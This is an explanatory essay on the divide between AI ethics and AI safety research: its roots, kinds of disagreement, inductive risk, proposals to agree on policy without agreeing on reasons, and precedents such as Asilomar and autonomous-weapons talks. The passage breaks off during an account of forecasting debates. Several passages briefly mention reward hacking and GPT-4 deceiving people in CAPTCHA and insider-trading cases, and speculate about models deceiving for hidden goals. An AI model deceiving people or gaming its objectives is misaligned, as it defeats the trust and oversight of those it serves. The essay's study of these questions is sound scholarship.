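# Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree, and whether it stops them from cooperating

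## Two research communities and three kinds of disagreement

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two communities. AI ethics deals mainly with harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and bad labour conditions. AI safety deals mainly with how more advanced systems could fail, escape human control or help people who want to do damage, with consequences as severe as human extinction. Both communities want AI to benefit people, and to outsiders their names look like synonyms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought they were until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) calls the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish. The two communities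 disagree over which problems should come first. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that this dispute increasingly shapes which AI risks governments and firms address.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe its work in terms of fairness (finding bias in data and models), accountability (establishing who is responsible when an automated decision causes harm) and transparency (making such decisions understandable to the people they affect). The field's two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), both began in 2018.

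AI safety began with philosophical writing, chiefly by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned concerns about such machines into an engineering agenda of five problems: side effects (damage a system does while pursuing its goal), reward hacking (scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration (trying new actions without causing accidents), and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, has heavily influenced the field. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts.

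The two communities also explain failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often suspect that the designers specified the system's objective badly. Ethics researchers look at the institutions and the history of inequality behind the system, and ask whose values the objective represented.

### Presentists and futurists

Before the dispute had its present names, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists", who thought attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who thought it should go to radically transformative AI that might come later.

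He traces the futurists to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to improve itself would leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and many came to think that talking about human-level AI would hurt their reputations. This remained largely true until deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to produce striking results, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the long-term question to a wide public. A backlash soon followed. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A year later Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that such worry was a distraction from the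 sexism and racism that developers were already building into machine-learning systems.

These camps do not quite match today's communities. Baum's presentists included most working AI researchers, some of whom thought the social effects of their work were someone else's responsibility. His futurists included people who mainly wanted to build a general intelligence because that had long been their field's great ambition. An ethicist and a programmer with no interest in ethics could both be presentists. Baum thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its own sake and people who care how it affects society. Most AI ethics and AI safety researchers would belong to the second group.

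Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that people who care about the long term should follow present issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly change what happens later. They also argued that people who care about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This gives each community a good reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't settle which of them should get the next grant, and much of the quarrel is about that.

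### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all kept the vocabulary of near and long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the vocabulary was part of the trouble. Writing about both communities together, under the name "AI ethics and society", they separated four dimensions that the two labels mix:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
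- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to keep to problems that people understand fairly well or to take on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

All four dimensions are matters of degree. Authors who used the labels switched between dimensions, sometimes within a single definition. For example, Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

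The slide hides research that is near-term on one dimension and long-term on another, such as work on the long-term impacts of present capabilities. Current algorithms might entrench inequality in ways that are very hard to reverse, and applications that rely on large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected this area, and placed most of their own work in it.

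Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity mainly as motives for choosing a topic. These motives conflict, because anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms may have to accept speculation. They suggest that this conflict is perhaps a central cause of the divide.

Their example of two people talking past each other begins with a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey in which he asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of his respondents, 67.5 percent said it would take more than 25 years, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Bostrom, Etzioni's target, had never claimed that superintelligence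 was close and had expressly said that his argument did not depend on it. Stuart Russell had himself given the "more than 25 years" answer in Etzioni's survey, and he was still worried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about danger in his own survey, and more than half of those who responded saw a chance of 15 percent or more that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

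So people who gave the same date drew opposite conclusions from it, and the date cannot have been the crux (the question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute). Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really differed on how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem now, where "tractable" means that extra effort would bring progress. That inference is plausible, but Etzioni mentions neither importance nor tractability in his published response to Dafoe and Russell. He stresses that scientists should assess claims about AI risk on the basis of data, which suggests that he and Bostrom also differed on how much weight an argument like Bostrom's deserves when there is little data. Dates do sometimes matter, though, and Prunkl and Whittlestone grant that much of the disagreement about advanced AI does seem to depend on whether large advances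 are possible any time soon.

Changing forecasts have since made the old labels less accurate. Häggström says the most ambitious analysis of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI 30 years away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposes that researchers stop using "long-term" to describe something that many leading experts think may happen this decade.

### Epistemic, normative and pragmatic disagreement

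In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) sorted the possible sources of the divide into epistemic, normative and pragmatic ones, and proposed that the two communities could agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Prunkl and Whittlestone had used only two headings, normative and empirical, and put tractability under the empirical one. A separate pragmatic heading is useful because a person can accept that a risk is real and important and still think that nobody can do anything helpful about it yet.

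An epistemic disagreement is about what is true or likely, or about what counts as evidence for it. Stix and Maas give the example of whether failures in present-day AI show in miniature what advanced systems will do, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. Häggström cites two cases in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed some skill at deception, one involving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) and one involving insider trading. He regards them as isolated and relatively harmless, but worries that a larger model of the same type might cross a threshold and learn to deceive systematically in pursuit of a hidden goal. Someone else could accept every detail of both cases and see no reason to expect this. Critics have also drawn the opposite kind of conclusion from GPT-4's failures. Arkoudas, for example, used a long list of its reasoning mistakes to deny that it behaved intelligently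 at all, and Häggström objects that humans make such mistakes too. More transcripts of GPT-4 might not settle either argument, because the parties disagree about what follows from the ones they have.

A normative disagreement is about what matters morally. Stix and Maas mention this kind in their introduction and conclusion but don't explain it in either the preprint or the journal version. Prunkl and Whittlestone give two examples: whether people have a special obligation to those alive today over those who will live in the future, and whether the worst-off members of society should come first. A researcher who believes the worst-off should come first is likely to work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about speculative risks.

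Baum observed that the moral split can even start from a shared principle. If all human lives count equally, including future ones, then effects on the far future become a key moral priority, because many more people could live in the future than are alive now. This view is now known as longtermism. Someone who reasons this way may pass over the racial bias that Crawford had criticised in software for assessing offenders, out of the same belief in equality that makes other people object to the software. The reasoning depends on a moral premise, that people who do not yet exist have an equal claim, and a factual one, that racial bias today will have little effect in the long run. Both are open to challenge. Baum says only that the factual premise may be true, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's worry about irreversible inequality counts against it.

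Shorter forecasts also make the case for AI safety less dependent on longtermism. If advanced AI could kill everyone within ten years, the victims would include most people now living, so people can want to prevent that without holding any theory about future generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe caricatures that spread when the camps do not talk, including the beliefs that AI safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism and that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

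Pragmatic disagreement concerns what people can usefully do now and how long the results will stay relevant, such as whether rules written today will still fit later systems. Stix and Maas describe two grounds for doubt. Future systems may differ so much technically from present ones that today's research will not apply, or they may be so remote that the regulatory environment will have changed by the time they arrive. In either case, it would be better to wait. Ng made a similar point about Mars when he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet nobody had yet set foot on.

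The strength of the doubt depends on the rule. California's B.O.T. Law requires AI systems to identify themselves as such. That duty does not depend on how the system works, so it would make as much sense for a far more capable chatbot. But a safety test that looks for the known weaknesses of one generation of models could be useless for the next. Stix and Maas think few people hold the pessimistic view deeply, but they cite no opinion survey to support this. They describe their whole map of the disagreements as an indicative sketch that interviews or surveys would improve.

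People who care most about the long term can have pragmatic doubts too. They may discount work on present harms because they expect much larger changes to overwhelm its effects. Stix and Maas answer that present harms can make a society more turbulent and so more vulnerable to later dangers, and that AI's effects on surveillance, jobs and the military will probably become more disruptive as the technology improves.

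### How much evidence is enough

In practice the three kinds of disagreement overlap, most of all over how probable a danger must be before it justifies far-reaching action. Stix and Maas class this question as epistemic and expect it to be hard to resolve. One possible reason, based on an argument in the philosophy of science, is that the question is partly moral.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. One would want high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project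 scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

This problem is called inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defines it as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. With any given test, a stricter standard produces fewer false positives (accepting a hypothesis that is false) but more false negatives (rejecting one that is true), and only a better test can reduce both. For example, when researchers use animal studies to find out whether chemicals such as dioxins cause cancer, a stricter standard of statistical significance makes them less likely to judge a harmless chemical dangerous but more likely to miss a harmful one.

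Hempel treated rules for accepting hypotheses as special cases of decision rules, such as the rule to maximise expected utility. A simplified calculation shows what this means for a warning about AI. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is correct, *L* the loss if it is correct and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of acting if it is mistaken. Assume that action would prevent the loss entirely, and leave out what action costs when the warning is correct. Then acting is the better choice when

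*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The threshold is one half if *L* and *C* are equal, and 1 percent if *L* is 99 times as large as *C*. Two researchers who both put *p* at 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, though neither has misread it. Someone who counts future generations in *L* will have a very low threshold. The threshold will be higher for someone who thinks a false alarm would do serious harm by drawing money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

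Rudner and Douglas both reject the idea that scientists should just report a probability *p* and leave the decision to others. Rudner argued that whoever reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. Douglas argues, more practically, that other people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them. Scientists also take inductive risks long before they announce a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide whether a piece of data is sound, or pick the assumptions for interpreting it, and policymakers never see most of those choices. A tester who has to decide whether an ambiguous reply from an AI model counts as deception is making this kind of choice.

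Even so, the probability of catastrophe is not itself a matter of values. Hempel held that a value judgement can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis, and Douglas agrees on that point. What GPT-4's deceptions imply about later models is therefore still an epistemic question, although deciding what to do about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is partly a normative one.

This argument is not specific to either camp. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks. They note that demands for "evidence-based policy" also served to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which is critical of much of the talk about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as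 a human's), applies inductive risk to how the term is defined. It argues that social and political values should influence which definition researchers accept, because a definition that values some goals, tasks or beings over others could have significant social effects.

### Researchers who fit neither camp

A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others, so someone can side with AI safety on the evidence and with AI ethics on what to do first, or the reverse. Baum already acknowledged that some experts supported both the presentist and the futurist claim. In a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Stix and Maas write that the disagreements do not fall neatly into two camps and that overlapping positions are "not uncommon".

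Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by whether they matched a list of safety keywords, a list of ethics keywords, or both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 27.0 percent had papers matching only safety keywords, 22.0 percent had papers matching only ethics keywords, and the other 51.0 percent were mixed. The mixed count is generous because one match from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and the words in a paper are only a rough guide to what its author believes. Only 9.5 percent of the papers matched keywords from both lists, so the papers divide much more sharply than their authors.

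## The 2021 proposal to agree on policy without agreeing on reasons

If half of the regular authors in these fields have worked on the topics of both, the two communities may be able to cooperate on policy long before they settle their disagreements. Stix and Maas made a detailed case for such cooperation in January 2021. They argued that both sides could support certain policies for different reasons, and that this was enough to act on. They did not want the communities to merge. They thought variety was generally good for a science, and they expected some policy projects to matter to only one side.

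The argument assumes that experts have much more influence as a united front than as scattered groups. Policymakers who hear two sets of experts competing for their attention may come to regard both as interest groups. Researchers who publicly dismiss each other's concerns can make this worse by giving policymakers an excuse to ignore proposals from either side. Stix and Maas contrast such divided experts with an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whom policymakers turn to for advice.

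In 2021 AI policy was a young field, and people could still choose how to describe its problems and which legal instruments to use. Stix and Maas expected those choices to become difficult to change. They also worried that other groups would organise faster and persuade governments to see AI mainly as an arms race. Their argument about timing is difficult to check. The European Union adopted its AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, in 2024, so policy could still be shaped three years after they wrote. But a law can also make later change harder, since anyone who wants different rules has to persuade legislators to amend it.

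They then argue that each side gives up less by cooperating than it seems to, since present harms affect later dangers and some rules outlast the systems they were written for. They add that even an old rule that fits a new problem badly may be the fastest tool available, and often better than waiting for legislators to write another. They also cite Baum's point about catastrophes in general, that measures that make a society more resilient in the long term often bring benefits soon, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons.

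### Agreement on results

To help researchers work together while their disagreements continue, Stix and Maas borrowed an idea from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how participants in a legal dispute can agree on an outcome without agreeing on fundamental principles. They settle on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

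One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. All of them can vote for the same law. This reverses the common advice that people who quarrel should go back to the principles they share. Sunstein thought that agreeing in this way made societies more stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extended the idea from courts to other parts of social life, including democratic discussion. They open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary aims.

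The most ambitious example Stix and Maas mention is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948 with eight abstentions and no votes against. While a UN commission was drafting it, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what they thought human rights were based on. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain later recalled someone's surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. A Catholic could derive the prohibition of slavery from natural law and a liberal could derive it from individual freedom, so both could support the article without either having to convert the other.

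The Declaration is an imperfect model for AI policy, though, because much of it is abstract and Stix and Maas want agreement on concrete policies. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, which help people write a constitution, from agreements on particular doctrines and practices, which help them live under one. Governments could all endorse a right to life while disagreeing about what it forbade, and they took another 18 years, until 1966, to turn the Declaration into treaties. Even then they wrote two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights.

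They also compare their idea to the "overlapping consensus" of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked how a society could stay just and stable when its citizens held conflicting religious and moral doctrines, and answered that each citizen could find reasons within their own doctrine to accept the same principles of justice. Like Sunstein, he let people keep different reasons, but he wanted them to agree on principles for their basic institutions and to stand by those principles even if their own group became strong enough to impose its will. Sunstein's judges may agree only on the decision in front of them and disagree about the next case. Researchers who support the same treaty on weapons have an agreement of Sunstein's kind. A common view of what justice requires from AI developers would be closer to Rawls's idea and much harder to reach.

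Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement only when two conditions hold. First, the underlying dispute must be intractable for now, either because nobody can expect a decisive answer soon or because the people involved lack the time to reason through it. Second, they must share a practical problem that needs urgent action. The conditions cover both scientific uncertainty and moral disagreement, so the method could apply to disputes over forecasts of advanced AI and over duties towards future people.

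Stix and Maas acknowledge that both conditions are open to dispute. When they recommended the method in 2021, they assumed that AI policy was urgent and that the debates would not end soon. They expected most people in AI policy to agree about the urgency. But someone who thinks that useful rules for advanced AI must wait until the technology is clearer will not agree, and whether to wait is one of the pragmatic disagreements the method was supposed to get around.

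A difference between courts and legislatures also complicates the borrowing. A judge has to decide the case that the litigants bring, whereas AI researchers choose which problems to bring to a government, and their reasons affect this choice even if they would vote the same way on every bill. Two researchers may both favour a law against AI-generated disinformation, while one thinks it deserves most of the legislature's time and the other thinks it deserves very little. Stix and Maas warn against treating policymakers' attention as zero-sum, but they don't show that it isn't. Their method is better suited to deciding whether to adopt a policy than to deciding what to do first, and the camps disagree mostly about what to do first.

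### Three precedents for a united front

Stix and Maas use three earlier technologies to argue that unity helps. Their paper is cautious about cause and effect, saying that fragmentation "may have contributed" to a poor result in one case. Their own summary, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), makes a stronger claim, calling collaboration "key" to the policy success of past expert communities. The historical record better supports the paper's more cautious claim.

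Nanotechnology is the warning example. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied that such assemblers could not exist, because the "fingers" they needed for handling atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Their exchange culminated in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, where Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, whose study Stix and Maas cite, argue that such media, halfway between journals and the popular press, turned ambiguous uncertainties into irreconcilable opposites and influenced both policy and research agendas.

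It is less clear that nanotechnologists lost political support. In the same week that the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years and providing for studies of the technology's effects on society. Drexler did lose, since little of the money went to his assemblers. That should worry researchers in either AI camp who expect to be on the losing side, but it doesn't show that public quarrels deprive a whole field of influence. It is also not obvious what position Drexler and Smalley could have presented together, since they disagreed about whether assemblers were chemically possible.

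The second precedent, Asilomar, is a better case for unity. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines with the same approach in 1976, so the scientists' consensus very probably shaped the policy.

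Critics of Asilomar object to how the scientists reached that consensus. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which left laboratory safety as the main subject to agree on. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later described how defining the problem so narrowly helped biologists keep control of their own regulation. The dispute continued in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and suspended the riskier experiments in the city for several months. Stix and Maas cite the view that the conference stimulated public discussion. It did, but some of that discussion came from people who resented having had no say.

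Berg's colleagues also had an advantage that the AI camps lack, because they belonged largely to one discipline and most of them wanted to get back to the same experiments. They had left out the most divisive moral questions, so they did not have to overcome a moral disagreement. AI researchers could do the same by cooperating only on issues both camps are comfortable with, but people excluded from the discussions might then raise the same complaint as Kennedy.

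The third precedent is missile defence. During the 1960s a group of American physicists and strategists argued that a system for shooting down nuclear missiles would encourage the Soviet Union to build more of them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler has described the group as an epistemic community whose ideas spread among American officials and, through meetings with Soviet scientists, to Moscow. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted such defences to two sites in each country. Stix and Maas attribute the group's success to its strong consensus on concrete policy goals, its public framing of the ethical stakes, and its contacts on both sides.

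American scientists were not united, however. Edward Teller and other prominent figures campaigned for missile defence, and in 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a proposal to stop the American system. There were also reasons for a treaty that had little to do with scientists' arguments. Missile defence was expensive, an attacker could defeat it with cheap decoys, and the Nixon administration found the system useful as a bargaining chip. If the scientists who wanted a treaty did make the difference, they did so as a cohesive, well-connected group despite public opposition from some of their colleagues, which is encouraging for one AI camp acting alone.

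In another respect, the ABM episode fits the proposal better than Stix and Maas noticed. Opponents of missile defence disagreed about what was wrong with it, but they could all ask Congress for the same thing. Some thought it would not work. Others thought it might work well enough to provoke the Soviet Union, and residents of suburbs near Chicago and Boston did not want nuclear-armed interceptors next door.

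### Research norms, public discourse and autonomy

Stix and Maas suggested four areas where the AI camps could agree on policy without agreeing on reasons: research norms, military uses of AI, the integrity of public discourse, and citizens' autonomy. As of December 2026, results in these areas are mixed.

Some people worry that published research will help criminals, spread misinformation or harm vulnerable groups, and others worry about the open development of much more advanced systems. Both can support a norm that researchers should think about misuse before they publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020 and moved the subject into a checklist the following year. But the agreement is limited, because a researcher looking for bias usually wants more access to models and training data, while one who fears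 open development may want outsiders to have less.

By 2026 the discussion had moved from what researchers publish to how companies contain their models. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents involving AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House a month earlier, but it had no formal enforcement mechanism. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He could have signed without changing that view, since engineering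 failures are also a reason to want safety standards. But he may have disliked the proposed remedy too, and leaving the reasons out of an agreement does not resolve a disagreement about the policy itself.

Legislatures have passed more laws on public discourse. The European AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) to disclose that AI made them, with some exceptions. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech and the legal immunity of online platforms have made such rules harder to write. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block certain election deepfakes. Agreement between AI ethics and AI safety researchers would not have removed either obstacle.

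The reasons differ most on citizens' autonomy. People concerned with present systems worry about companies and officials using personal data to steer behaviour without accountability. The long-term worry is "value lock-in", in which one generation or regime uses technology to preserve its values indefinitely. The AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that cause significant harm and some kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or firms rate people by their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on extreme risks, asked the EU in 2022 to strengthen the provisions on manipulation, and European digital-rights groups campaigned for wider prohibitions in the same law. This is roughly what Stix and Maas had in mind. It is hard to tell how much either side contributed, because European legislators had their own concerns and were also hearing from companies and national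 governments.

### Autonomous weapons

Military AI offers the fullest test of the proposal because cooperation there began earlier. Stix and Maas cited it as an area with years of shared effort. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012, campaigns for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The treaty would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. The coalition now has more than 300 members, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's leaders include the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman, whose work is much closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

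In 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Fortune (2018) listed Bostrom among the institute's board members and reported that 26 countries, including China, had by then endorsed a ban. Amnesty International UK (2020) later published a campaign toolkit that asked university departments and individual academics to sign the pledge. Amnesty, a human rights organisation, was therefore collecting signatures for a document written by people best known for worrying about human extinction, and neither group had to accept the other's priorities.

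Their difficulty was with governments. States have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty, although more than 120 countries support negotiating one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to separate talks in New York, which officials from 96 countries attended.

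The states that belong to the convention met again in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, Amnesty, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States suggested five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the negotiators emerged early on 21 November with a compromise that gives them two years to develop rules, which may or may not be legally binding.

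Both camps were disappointed, having worked for more than an extension of the U.N. talks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Stop Killer Robots criticizes a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains that states have settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

The two sides' reasons still differ, but each has also used language usually associated with the other. Before the conference, the human rights groups named algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability among their concerns. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Alabama Public Radio that the weapons were likely to spread, because individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them. But Tegmark spoke of atrocities that the weapons make possible now, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned of "existential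 dangers".

A long campaign with support from both camps, the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general, the Pope and most of the world's governments has therefore produced two more years of discussion. Without the cooperation there might have been even less, and the lopsided vote in the General Assembly suggests that many governments agreed with the campaigners, perhaps because the campaign had persuaded them. The obstacle was a few military powers that wanted fewer restrictions and could use the consensus rule to avoid them. Agreement among experts was not enough to overcome that.

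### Three weaknesses that the proposal admits

Stix and Maas's first reservation about the method is that such agreements can be brittle. People who have never examined their differences don't know where their agreement stops, and a change in the technology may suddenly reveal it. Suppose, for example, that an army builds an autonomous weapon that tells soldiers from civilians better than people can, and manages to keep it out of everyone else's hands. This would remove much of Hehir's worry about proliferation. It would not answer the objection of Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, who told Alabama Public Radio that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line and is "not something that you can fix with better technology". People who had supported the same treaty for these different reasons would then want different exceptions to it.

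The agreements are also a stopgap. If the camps unite quickly behind one policy, they may never have the debate that would have led both to prefer another. For example, they might agree on a voluntary code for publishing research and never discover that both would rather have independent inspectors in the laboratories. Stix and Maas accept that deeper inquiry is necessary in the longer term, but they do not say who should restart the argument once a coalition has formed. This seems a serious omission, because coalitions usually hold together by avoiding the subjects that would split them.

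Their last worry is that people may agree on vague principles instead of policies. Almost anyone can sign "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests would commit the signatories to something specific. They call an agreement on principles alone the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from discussing their differences and doesn't change what anyone does. Many AI ethics codes had already drawn this criticism by 2021. The Geneva decision is similarly vague. Governments that could not agree promised to "elaborate" on a possible accord, a word that suits both Brazil, which wants binding rules, and the United States, which wants optional ones.

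## Forecasters and AI risk experts debate for eight weeks

In 2021 Stix and Maas assumed that the dispute over AI risk would not end soon. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk to debate it for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the participants learned to describe each other's arguments well but hardly changed their minds. Most of the same researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

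FRI had run a similar project in 2022, a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and could not absorb it while working on a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

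The second study, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI and used a format called adversarial collaboration. Opponents must show they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would narrow their disagreement.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

FRI recruited the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from its tournament. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

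Neither group represented AI ethics. A superforecaster who doubts that AI will kill everyone may have no opinion about biased hiring software. The study therefore tests one epistemic disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, over the probability of catastrophe, and leaves out most of the others.

The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the project and helped design it. Its staff recommended participants for the concerned group and background reading for the sceptics. If a catastrophe happened, a panel of researchers it employed would judge whether AI had caused it. The concerned experts therefore came largely from one social network, close to the funder and to effective altruism, and other people worried about AI might have argued differently. The sceptics also got extra reading and question sessions with people who study AI risk. This should have made them easier to persuade,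 so the funder's influence does not explain why they barely changed their minds.

A more serious limit is that FRI chose people because they disagreed. It left out everyone in the middle, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. It also sought participants who collaborate well, which probably made the debate more civil than the one on social media.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants wrote out their reasoning on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which here meant questions about the near future whose answers would change a forecast for 2100. FRI turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten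 minutes each to forecast, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions.

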